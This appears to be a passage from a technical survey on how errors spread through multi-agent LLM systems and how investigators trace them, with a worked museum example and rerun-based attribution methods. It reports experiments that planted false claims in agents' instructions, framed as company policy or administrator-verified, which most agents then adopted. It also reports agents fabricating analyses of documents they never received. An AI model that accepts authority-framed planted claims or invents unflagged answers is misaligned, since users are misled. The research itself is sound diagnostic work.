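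A message can be clear but wrong. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped or altered limits, such as a maximum price, when they delegated work. The receiver could then follow its instructions exactly and still overspend. As with the garbled tasks in Who&When, the error lies in an earlier handoff, from the user to the delegating agent.

### Errors on both sides

In some of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent asked another agent to analyse a document that only the first agent had. Some recipients replied that they did not have the document. Others wrote an answer based on assumptions without mentioning that it was missing. The bad analysis required both the sender's mistaken request and the recipient's made-up answer, so either agent could have prevented it.

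Before assigning blame, an investigator should check whether the handoff included the information the receiver needed. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a model that takes over a task and repeats an operation another model has already completed. The repeated operation alone doesn't reveal the cause. If the handoff message left out the completed operation, the sender or the software that wrote the message caused the problem. If the message included it, the receiver failed to use it.

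When both agents contributed to a failure, experts may reasonably blame different steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to examine 289 runs independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. In an illustrative case, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they disagree about where the run went wrong.

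These figures suggest that a single agreed label, like those in Who&When, hides a good deal of disagreement. They don't show how often two agents shared the fault, because a specialist could also overlook a mistake or mark a harmless step.

BLADE also has to choose one step. Its instructions tell Jev that the responsible agent may not be the author of the decisive step, and Jev answers a separate question about the agent. BLADE discards that answer and assigns responsibility to the author of the chosen step. The method from In and colleagues instead keeps every marked step and ranks the steps by the share of specialists who marked them. The result could then include both the mistaken request and the made-up analysis, but the ranking would measure how many specialists agreed, not how much each step contributed to the failure.

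## Measuring how paths amplify an error

To measure how much a step amplified an error, an investigator first has to decide whether to look for greater severity, wider reach or greater confidence.

### Severity, reach and confidence

Severity is how far a claim is from the truth, or how much harm it would do. In the museum run, severity stays the same throughout, because the research agent's figure, the daily visitors, the ticket income and the final answer are all ten times too high. If the editor had instead assumed that the two analyses covered different groups of visitors and added them together to get 24 million, the figure would have been twenty times too high, and step 5 would have made the error more severe.

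Reach is the number of steps that contain or rely on the error. In the museum run, it grows from one step to three when the analysts use the research agent's report, and to five by the end. Reach can grow without further mistakes because several agents can read the same message.

Confidence is how certain the agents or the user are that the claim is true. Suppose the research agent gets one figure in ten wrong. Both analyses used the same report from that agent, so the risk that the visitor count is wrong is still one in ten. A user who reads "confirmed by two analyses" may assume the risk is one in a hundred, which is how often two research agents would both be wrong if they had looked up the count separately and made their mistakes independently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes errors that gain authority each time an agent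 relays them.

An investigator measures a change in severity by comparing the claim with the correct answer, and a change in reach by counting the affected steps in a forward trace. To measure a change in confidence, the investigator has to compare the wording of successive steps and trace supposedly independent claims back to see whether they share a source.

### Comparing runs with and without an error

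*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method for estimating how much of an error each agent passes on. It pairs an ordinary run, which serves as the reference, with a second run on the same question. In the second run, the researchers insert an error and keep the model, the workflow and all other settings the same.

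Researchers insert errors because many communication faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing to reproduce by watching a working system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). Developers can make paired runs with existing software, though they may have to do the comparison themselves. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, keeps matching records of normal and altered runs but does not yet compare them.

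REPA treats every call to an agent as a separate step. A scoring model compares the agent's input in the two runs, then its output. It rates each difference from 0 to 1 on four criteria: factual errors, hallucination (made-up content), unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

In a paired version of the museum run, the research agent would report 1.2 million in the reference run and 12 million in the altered one. If the first analyst's inputs differed by 0.8 and its outputs by 0.72, the analyst would pass on 90% of the difference. If the analyst instead checked the table and went back to 1.2 million, its outputs would differ by close to 0.

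A large difference does not always mean a large error, because the reference run may contain mistakes that an agent in the altered run happens to fix. The scoring model therefore also grades the errors in each output separately, so the researchers can tell a correction from a new mistake.

Paired runs can miss false confidence. In the reference version of the museum run, both analysts would agree on 1.2 million, so the editor would probably write "confirmed by two analyses" there too. The phrase would be just as unjustified in that run, even though the figure is correct. If the phrase appears in both runs, REPA would detect only the change in the figure. None of its four ratings measures confidence directly.

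### Adding up the paths

For each agent call, REPA estimates how much of each upstream difference gets into the agent's input and how much of the input difference remains in its output.

input difference = *A* × (differences in everything that feeds into the input)

output difference = *M* × (input difference)

*A* is the input-assembly map and *M* is the agent-response map. Both are matrices, because each difference consists of four ratings and one kind of problem can lead to another. For example, a factual error in the input may predict made-up content in the output.

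The two maps describe different weaknesses. If the software cuts the research agent's report out of an analyst's input, the assembly map will have a low value for that source. If the analyst receives the wrong figure but corrects it, the response map will have a low value. The error stops in both cases, but only the second shows that the analyst can catch mistakes.

Yu and colleagues fit the maps on one set of questions, using linear regression that does not allow negative values, and then keep them fixed for new questions. On a new question, REPA measures the difference only where the error enters, and predicts the difference at every later step from its predictions for the steps before.

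For a link from step *u* to step *v*, the amount passed on is *v*'s response map multiplied by the part of *v*'s assembly map that applies to *u*. Let *W* be the matrix of these values for every link in the run. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the effect of all paths with two links, multiplying again gives those with three, and so on. The total is:

*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*<sup>2</sup> + … + *W*<sup>*L*</sup>

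*I* is the identity matrix, which represents the effect at the step itself, and *L* is the number of links in the longest path. An agent that takes several turns appears as several steps, so the graph has no loops and the sum always ends. The predicted difference in the final answer is then:

*C* × *S* × *M* × *B* × *z*

Here *z* is the initial difference, *B* places it in the input of every agent that receives it directly, *M* now contains the response maps of all the agents, and *C* picks out the final answer.

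The calculation is easier to follow with one rating instead of four. Suppose that, in the museum run, each link from the research agent to the analysts (2–3 and 2–4) passes on 0.9 of the difference. Each link from the analysts to the editor (3–5 and 4–5) passes on 0.7, and the link from the editor to the final answer (5–6) passes on all of it.

| Step | Paths from step 2 | Difference relative to step 2 |
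|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2–4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2–3–5 and 2–4–5 | 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 |
| 6 | 2–3–5–6 and 2–4–5–6 | 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 |

Each path carries 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.63 of the original difference to the final answer. Together they carry 1.26 times the original, so the difference grows by 26%. No single handoff enlarges it, so an investigator who examined handoffs one at a time would miss the growth at step 5, where the paths meet.

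The contributions of paths of different lengths add up in the same way. If the editor had also read the research agent's report directly, and that link passed on 0.2, the path 2–5–6 would bring the total to 1.46.

These sums are approximations. If the research agent's report differs from the reference by 0.5, the predicted rating for the final answer is 0.63, which is possible. If it differs by 0.9, the prediction is 1.13, but no rating can exceed 1. Real responses must level off as the difference grows, and Yu and colleagues say that their formula does not imply that text generation is linear.

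The formula also assumes that each path's contribution doesn't depend on what happens on the others. If only the first analyst had used the wrong figure, the editor would have seen 12 million in one analysis and 1.2 million in the other, and might have checked the table. The error would then have added much less than 0.63. Because both analysts were wrong, the editor saw no discrepancy, so two copies of the error could do more than twice the damage of one.

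Mistakes in the fitted maps also propagate along the paths. If REPA's prediction for the first analyst is too low by 0.1, its prediction for the final answer will be too low by 0.07. A mistake of 0.1 in its prediction for the editor would cause a mistake of 0.1 in its prediction for the final answer.

### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models of 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. They used six workflows: a sequence of agents, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

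They compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the final difference straight from the initial one. The first multiplies the overall size of the difference by one number, the second uses one number for each rating, and the third, direct regression, uses a full matrix. The rank correlation in the table measures how well a method orders the test conditions by how much the inserted error changed the answer, with 1 meaning perfect order. The average error is the typical gap between a predicted and a measured rating.

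| Method | Rank correlation (9B / 14B / 122B) | Average error (9B / 14B / 122B) |
|---|---|---|
| One number overall | 0.04 / 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.29 / 0.27 |
| One number per rating | 0.09 / 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.26 |
| Direct regression | 0.46 / 0.58 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.22 |

REPA was far better at ranking the conditions, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. An average error of more than 0.2 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could use REPA to choose the workflow that lets the least error through, but not to estimate with much confidence how much a particular answer will degrade.

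Some of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from knowing where the error entered. Its calculation starts from the actual entry point, whereas direct regression uses one matrix for all entry points in a workflow. Fitting a separate regression for each entry point would test more fairly whether following the paths helps.

The results varied more across a broader set of ten subjects. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On questions about DNA, REPA had a correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02. On photosynthesis, it still ranked the conditions well (0.82), but its average error was 0.39.

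These figures all depend on the scoring model. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro after comparing its judgements of 200 pairs of answers with the combined judgements of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucination, and it was weaker and less consistent for the other two ratings. Since the reference judgements also came from language models, all three models could miss the same errors.

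This check does not validate the prediction tests, because they used an older scoring procedure. There, the scoring model also received information about the intended error and an instruction not to treat it as evidence. If this information influenced the model anyway, it may have found traces of the inserted error where there were none. That could have made the errors look easier to predict than they were.

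REPA also needs many paired runs. For the six agents that Yu and colleagues tested with the 14-billion-parameter model, estimates of each agent's response varied between samples, but the range was about a fifth as wide with 100 measurements as with five. They recommend 100 as a practical default, which is reasonable for a workflow that a company runs every day but too many for investigating one unusual failure.

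### One wrong copy or many

In the same experiments, an error lowered accuracy much more when agents shared it. When Yu and colleagues gave the altered information to every agent that received the shared input, accuracy averaged over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they inserted the error into only one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

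The shared version resembles a corrupted museum table, where checking the source doesn't help, while the single version resembles a misreading, which any agent that still has the correct table can fix. The shared version also puts more copies of the error into the run, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more wrong copies from the effect of having no correct one.

Without errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when its agents shared an error. The loss also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the workflow with repeated feedback.

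### Separating new errors from inherited ones

With a pair of runs, REPA can also work backwards to the agent where a problem began. It measures how much worse each agent performed than in the reference run, then subtracts the decline that its sources would explain:

suspicion = decline in this agent's work − decline expected from its sources

Negative results count as zero, and the agent with the highest score is the main suspect.

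Suppose the research agent's work in the museum run declined by 0.5, each analyst's by 0.45 and the editor's by 0.63, and the fitted weights match the links in the earlier example. The research agent scores 0.5, because the table it read was correct. The analysts score 0, because the research agent's decline accounts for all of theirs (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). The editor also scores 0, because the two analysts' declines account for all of the editor's (2 × 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.63).

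This points to the origin and rules out the carriers, but it also rules out the editor, where the error grew. The editor would be flagged only if it did worse than it usually does with two faulty sources. To find the amplifier as well, an investigator has to look at the path sums, which show the rise from 0.45 to 0.63 at step 5.

In a test on new questions, REPA identified the source of the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only the differences at each agent. Its false positive rate was 5%, compared with 23% for the other method. Yu and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and the test was much easier than a real investigation. They always disabled the agent that produced the first draft, so always choosing that agent would have been right every time. They also told it to return a placeholder instead of an answer, which is easier to notice than a plausible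 wrong number. The test used a simpler version of REPA that recorded only whether each agent had produced any real content.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents and let each method restore one agent's original instructions. Accuracy was about 17% with the agents disabled, 31% when REPA chose which one to restore, and 32% with no agents disabled. In runs without inserted errors, they also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens than no retrieval.

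REPA compared each failed run with a healthy run of the same question in both the source test and the restoration test. An investigator of a real failure usually has only the failed run. If the research agent misread the table, there may be no matching run in which it read the table correctly, and without one the investigator cannot calculate how far each agent's work declined.

### How a false claim spreads over several rounds

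REPA follows the differences through one completed run. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead models how one false claim spreads among agents that exchange messages over several rounds. Its graph has a node for each agent rather than each step, and its links are read edges.

An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states it or relies on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. Let *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*. In the next round, the probability is:

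*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))]

The product (∏) covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one agent's adoption of the claim leads a reader to adopt it too. δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, for example after checking or forgetting it. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep believing the claim, and the second covers those that newly adopt it. The average of *s<sub>i</sub>* over all agents measures reach.

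Unlike REPA's sums, these probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose the museum factors of 0.9 and 0.7 were chances of adoption (the model uses a single β for every link). Each path would have a 0.63 chance of delivering the error to the editor, so the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.86, compared with REPA's sum of 1.26. The second analyst makes the editor more likely to receive the error but doesn't make the error larger.

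The model treats the adoption of the claim by different agents as independent, so it can give the wrong probability when they share a source. Suppose there were only a 50% chance that the research agent misread the table. The editor's chance of getting the error would then be half of 0.86, or 0.43. The model would give 0.53, because it treats the two analysts as separate risks even though both depend on the same misreading.

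Xie and colleagues use the model to estimate, early on, whether a false claim will spread. When few agents have adopted it, the number grows by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) each round. *A* is the matrix of links between agents, and ρ(*A*), its spectral radius, measures how fast the number of routes multiplies as they get longer. The claim tends to spread if the factor is above 1, which means:

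βρ(*A*) > δ

For example, if each of five agents reads the other four, every extra link multiplies the number of routes by four, so ρ(*A*) = 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the growth factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the claim spreads. If better checking raises δ to 0.5, the factor falls to 0.9 and the claim dies out.

In a graph without loops, such as the museum run, routes have a maximum length, so ρ(*A*) = 0 and the criterion never gives a warning. But the museum error reached the final answer. The criterion tests whether a claim keeps spreading round after round, so it is unsuitable for judging a workflow that passes each message forward once.

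The criterion may not distinguish well between workflows with loops either. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to observed runs with four layouts of agents, and their estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025. With δ this low, almost any loop would trigger a warning. They describe their risk indicator, the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ, as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

### Experiments on six frameworks

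Xie and colleagues tested how far a false claim would spread in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put a false notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some systems with agents assigned to review the work.

How the claim spread depended on the layout. In chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), it advanced one agent at a time. In star layouts (LangGraph and CrewAI), where a central agent directs the others, it spread to the other agents once the central agent adopted it. In meshes (AutoGen and CAMEL), it reached nearly every agent within three message steps.

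In the star layouts, an error that started with the central agent reached 100% of agents in both frameworks. An error that started with one of the other agents reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A forward trace from a central agent will therefore usually cover much more of the run than a trace from another agent, even if the original mistake was no worse.

However, the complete spread in five frameworks came from a claim placed in an agent's instructions, which agents normally follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as a message instead, the rate at which it affected the final output was near zero in most tests and reached 46.7% at most, for MetaGPT on one set of tasks. A misreading such as the museum error is also passed on in ordinary messages, but it may be more convincing than an inserted claim because it comes from the agent whose job is to supply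 the figure.

The wording made a large difference. When the researchers presented the false claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it affected the final output in 85% to 100% of runs with every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32% to 52%. These tests did not include the paper's proposed protective layer. False authority can therefore increase an error's reach, so an editor's use of "confirmed" may affect later agents as well as the user.

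Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. A later correction therefore has more work to repair, but the count would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

### When agents weaken an error

Agents can also reduce an error as they pass it on. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages. Some of these faults make an error worse in only one way. For example, sending a message many times increases its reach, while deleting "likely" from an uncertain claim increases the confidence with which it is stated.

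Systems in which agents returned to earlier work and revised it neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse. In the model in *From Spark to Fire*, loops help errors spread. These findings can both hold because a loop gives a false claim more chances to spread, which raises ρ(*A*), and gives agents more chances to catch it, which can raise δ. The outcome depends on whether agents check the work when it comes back or simply reuse it.

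Jia and colleagues also found that more advanced models were better at reasoning about meaning but more vulnerable to corrupted instructions, because they followed them more strictly. In one fault, "blind trust", an agent's instructions told it to accept everything from another agent as true. If the museum editor had such an instruction, a more advanced model could be less likely to go back to the table, which would make the error harder to stop.

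The form of an error also affects how far it spreads. A tool call with a missing bracket fails at once, so other agents are unlikely to build on its result. A plausible false figure raises no error message, and agents can use it for many steps. An investigator may therefore see many harmless formatting failures near the start of a log and overlook the well-formed mistake that spread.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured whether errors grow or shrink when agents revise an answer in turn. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. A program divided every answer into claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported). An answer's score was the average of its claims' scores, and the amplification factor was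 the last agent's score divided by the first's.

In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27, a factor of 0.64. In chains of two, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35, a factor of 0.84. The researchers also matched claims between one agent's answer and the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Hallucination preserved | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 19.4% |
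| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 7.3% |
| Correct claim damaged or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened a claim in 54.6% of cases and amplified one in 7.3%. But factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, because agents sometimes removed or distorted correct information along with false information.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. In the main experiment, the average score for first agents exactly matches GPT-5.3's average, and the average for last agents in three-agent chains exactly matches LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's, so apparently GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA always wrote third. The score could then have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, even if it did little to correct those it received.

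A separate test with the models in different orders suggests that some of the effect is real. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 when it wrote first, but 0.33 and 0.34 in the two orders where it wrote last, so its answers were better supported when it had earlier ones to work from.

The task also made corrections likely. Every agent in these chains worked on the same answer, so each had a reason to reconsider the earlier claims. The museum analysts, by contrast, used the visitor figure to calculate something else. The published tables don't give separate results for the runs with inserted errors. Those results would show more directly how often agents caught a known mistake.

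An average over claims can hide an error that nobody fixed. Suppose one agent's answer contains five claims, two of them false, and the next agent repeats all five and adds five true ones. If false claims score 1 and true ones 0, the average falls from 0.4 to 0.2, an amplification factor of 0.5, even though both false claims remain and the second agent may state them more confidently. An investigator has to follow a particular false claim from step to step to find out whether the path amplified it.

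## Checking a traced path by correcting a step and rerunning

A backward trace can lead to a suspected origin, and an audit can show that an agent misread its source there, but neither shows that the misreading caused the failure. To test that, the investigator needs a counterfactual rerun, which means correcting the misread step and running the system again.

In *GraphTracer*, Zhang and colleagues define a root cause by this test. Let Ω(τ) = 1 if run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails (the reverse of Z in the definition of the decisive error). Let R<sub>v</sub>(τ) be the run that results from correcting the information at step *v* and carrying the correction through every step that depends on it. Step *v* is a root cause if:

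Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R<sub>v</sub>(τ)) = 1

In other words, the run failed, and it would have succeeded with step *v* corrected.

### Which steps pass

Suppose the museum editor keeps a figure whenever at least one analysis supports it.

| Corrected step | What follows | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (research agent) | Both analyses start from 1.2 million | Right |
| 3 (first analyst) | The second analysis still supports 12 million, so the editor keeps it | Wrong |
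| 4 (second analyst) | The first analysis still supports 12 million, so the editor keeps it | Wrong |
| 5 (editor) | The editor writes 1.2 million | Right |
| 6 (final answer) | The user receives 1.2 million | Right |

Steps 2, 5 and 6 pass because every path from the misreading to the user runs through them. Each analyst is on only one of the two paths. The test therefore finds bottlenecks, which can include the amplifier and the symptom as well as the origin.

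The result also depends on how later agents behave. If the editor went back to the table whenever the analyses disagreed, correcting step 3 alone would rescue the run. The test would then attribute the failure to the first analyst, even though that agent had calculated correctly from a wrong figure.

Step 5 passes because a correct figure there would repair the final answer, but this does not show that the editor amplified the error. If the investigator undid only the amplification, by changing "confirmed by two analyses" to "based on one unchecked report", the answer would still be 12 million and the run would still fail. To find the amplifier, the investigator has to compare what the editor received with what it wrote.

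GraphTracer's formula gives a set of steps, so choosing one requires another rule. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows Who&When in choosing the earliest step that passes the test, which is step 2 in the museum run. This convention is sensible because an early fix protects every later step, but it doesn't follow from the test. When two agents work at the same time, which step counts as earliest may depend only on the order in which the log lists them.

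### Two separate errors

Suppose the user also asked for the museum's opening hours, and another agent got those wrong. If correcting a step may fix only the mistake made there, no single correction passes the test, as with the decisive error. If the investigator may write the full correct answer at any step, correcting the final step passes, but this identifies only the symptom.

One solution is to score each claim separately. Correcting the research agent then counts as fixing the visitor figure, whether or not the opening hours are right. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method that edits a suspect step and reruns from there, compares the new run with the original on a progress score as well as on success. The progress score could rise after only one of two necessary fixes.

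Investigators can also correct steps in combination, but a 50-step run has 1,225 pairs to test. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting steps by estimating Shapley values, which average a step's effect over the possible orders of correction. If a run contains two mistakes and either alone would cause failure, the first correction changes nothing and the second makes the run succeed. Each mistake is corrected second in half the orders, so its value is one half.

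### How to rerun part of a run

The investigator starts by restoring the agents' inputs, memory, files and outside data to their state just before the suspect step. DoVer keeps all earlier steps unchanged. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts from a saved bundle, and only at model calls its software can replay.

Restoring a state can fail without any obvious sign, so it is worth replaying the original steps unaltered and comparing the tool results with the log. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies which reconstructed states are suitable for later analysis, but does not treat matching results as evidence that a repair would work.

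*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a training method for programming agents, tested the effect of imperfect replay by replacing some tool outputs with outputs from other reruns. Performance fell gradually, and using two corrected reruns instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. However, averaging over reruns does not generally remove a systematic fault. For example, if the restored museum database lacked last year's table, every rerun would fail.

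The correction should change as little as possible. In the museum run, it would replace "12 million" with "1.2 million" and leave the rest of the message unchanged. If the investigator also added "check this against the table", a later success might be due to that advice rather than the corrected figure. *Repair or Resample?* keeps the judge's reasoning and anything derived from the evaluator out of its corrections, which reduces the risk of giving the agents the answer.

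The investigator then has to decide which later steps to regenerate. GraphTracer's definition and the definition of the decisive error both leave open whether the agents write the later steps again or someone adjusts them to match the correction. This matters for step 3 because the editor keeps 12 million if the agents write the steps again, but step 3 passes if someone adjusts the editor's figure to match the corrected analysis.

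Regenerating everything after the correction is closest to a real run, but *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that full reruns are costly and hard to interpret, since later steps may change for reasons unrelated to the correction. Regenerating only the forward trace avoids some of that variation but relies on a complete graph. If the graph lacked the edge from step 2 to step 4, correcting step 2 would leave the second analysis at 12 million. The editor would keep the wrong figure, and the true origin would fail the test. It is safer to regenerate every step that read the corrected message, directly or indirectly, even if no use edge shows that the step drew on the message.

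Some tools have real effects, so an agent that sent an email or placed an order in the original run might do so again in the rerun. To prevent this, the software can return the saved result if the agent repeats the same call, or send new calls to a disposable copy of the database or website. If neither is possible, the rerun has to stop before the call.

Reusing saved results can also lead to the wrong verdict. Suppose the research agent had asked the database for the wrong year, and the investigator corrected the query but kept the saved table. The agent would still receive the wrong year's figures, so the rerun would fail even though the query was the origin of the error.

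### Successes that happen by chance

Because agents' outputs vary, a failed run may succeed when rerun without any correction. If uncorrected runs succeed 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five reruns is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%. An investigator who accepted a correction after a single success in five reruns would accept a useless one that often.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses reruns to score diagnoses, cites a set of failures of which unguided reruns repaired 6.9%. If each rerun had that chance of success, five reruns with a useless correction would produce at least one success about 30% of the time.

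Requiring more successes reduces the problem. For an assumed success rate of 10% without a correction, the table compares a useless correction with one that raises the rate to 60%.

| Rule for accepting a step | Accepts the useless correction | Accepts the effective correction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 5 | 41% | 99% |
| At least 3 successes in 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| At least 4 successes in 10 | 1.3% | 95% |

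Even under the last rule, an investigator who tested 20 harmless steps would have a 23% chance of wrongly accepting at least one, compared with about 4% for three harmless steps. A good backward trace leaves fewer steps to test, which makes the test more reliable and requires fewer reruns.

The chance of an accidental success also depends on where the rerun starts. Suppose the research agent misreads the table only once in 20 attempts, and the other agents behave the same way every time. A rerun from step 1 will usually succeed because the research agent reads the table again, but a rerun that keeps step 2 as written cannot succeed because step 2 contains the wrong figure.

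*ReplayRCA* deals with this by restoring the same state for two sets of reruns, one with the original action and one with the changed action. It defines *causal repair* as the difference between their success rates. In the museum run, step 1 contains no error, so its "correction" is a harmless rewording. The results for that run would be as follows.

| Rerun from | Success with the original step | Success with the corrected step | Difference (percentage points) |
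|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Step 3 or 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Step 5 or 6 | 0% | 100% | 100 |

An investigator who looked only at the corrected runs and chose the earliest passing step would pick step 1 and blame a correct table. The comparison rules out step 1, but steps 5 and 6 still pass. *ReplayRCA* allows for this limit by giving a diagnosis credit for an effective intervention, even if it isn't the earliest cause.

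*Causal Agent Replay* has the same agent regenerate a step instead of correcting it, then measures how the outcomes shift. It includes a rule for what it calls the "run-forward confound", which is apparently the problem with step 1. Resampling step 2 would expose the error if the research agent rarely misread the table, but if it misread the table every time, the outcome would stay the same even though step 2 was the origin.

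Comparisons like these take a lot of computation without a short list of suspected steps. In a 50-step run, restarting once after each step would regenerate a total of 1,225 later steps. Doing ten reruns with each original step and ten with its correction would raise the total to 24,500. Testing only three suspected steps this way would regenerate fewer than 3,000.

### AgenTracer's labels

Counterfactual reruns can also label training data, so experts don't have to read each log. In AgenTracer (ICLR 2026), Zhang and colleagues collected 4,655 runs from multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general questions, and labelled the decisive error in 2,476 of them.

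For a failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 acts as the analyser and receives the log, any error messages and the correct solution. It starts with the first step and proposes a small correction that should not reveal the full solution, and the system reruns the remaining steps. If the new run fails, the analyser moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

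This procedure reruns each corrected step only once and doesn't rerun the original action for comparison. If every rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, the search would stop before reaching a decisive error at step 10 in 61% of cases (1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>), so the labels would tend to be too early. The analyser is also given the solution, so a "small correction" might reveal part of the answer despite its instructions.

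Unlike this procedure, the published prompt has the analyser choose the mistaken step itself. If the system used that prompt to choose each step, the label would go to the first step chosen whose correction worked, which might not be the earliest such step in the run.

Like GraphTracer, AgenTracer also corrupts successful runs and reruns them. If a run now fails, the corrupted step is labeled as the cause. Zhang and colleagues treat this label as correct by definition. But a system that succeeds 70% of the time can fail a rerun by chance, so some of these failures may be unrelated to the injected fault.

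AgenTracer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels, reads a log and predicts the responsible agent and step. If its answer is correctly formatted, half of the reward depends on the agent and half on the step. A guess one step away from the label gets 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away gets 14%. Distance is measured by position in the log, not along the dependency graph. If the label for the museum run were step 2, blaming the correct table at step 1 would get the same step reward as blaming the first analyst at step 3.

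Despite these weaknesses, training on the labels improved the model. Without the correct answers, the original model found the labelled step in 3.5% of Who&When's hand-built runs and 5.6% of the automatically assembled ones. After training, these figures rose to 20.7% and 37.3%, about level with the 19.0% and 38.8% scored by Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training.

In one example, a system gave the wrong answer when asked to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. AgenTracer-8B traced the mistake to step 2, where an agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11. The untrained model attributed the mistake to a code error at step 6.

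Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors. They do not separately report how much computing the reruns that produced the labels required.

### EDGE's validated graph

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to test the edges of a graph instead of individual suspected steps. The graph's nodes are categories of error, such as "formatting errors", rather than steps. An edge means that one kind of error tends to lead to another across many runs.

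Hou and colleagues built one graph for each of two benchmarks. TRAIL has 148 runs on general questions and programming tasks, with 841 errors labelled by location and sorted into 19 categories. MAST has 393 recorded conversations between agents, labelled with 13 categories of error. MAST does not include error locations, so they used GPT-4o to estimate where each category first occurred.

The method proposed an edge from category A to category B only if A came first in most runs that contained both, and B was more common in runs with A than in those without it. This produced 27 edges for TRAIL and 43 for MAST. A statistical procedure that penalises unnecessary edges reduced these to 13 and 23.

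For each remaining edge, the researchers selected runs in which A came before B. GPT-4o rewrote the step containing A, using a template for that category. The templates forbid inventing tool results, and many also forbid adding unsupported facts or fixing later errors directly. The system then generated the rest of the run with all tool outputs unchanged. One judge model checked that the correction had removed A, and another checked whether B was still present.

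The effect of an edge is the average drop in B's presence. Every selected run originally contained B, so this is the share of valid reruns in which B disappeared. Hou and colleagues kept an edge if this share was above 0.15.

| | TRAIL | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Edges tested | 13 | 23 |
| Edges kept | 12 (92%) | 11 (48%) |
| Valid reruns in total | 308 | 396 |
| Median reruns per edge | 16 | 8 |
| How the reruns worked | The agent's model ran again | GPT-4o imagined the continuation |

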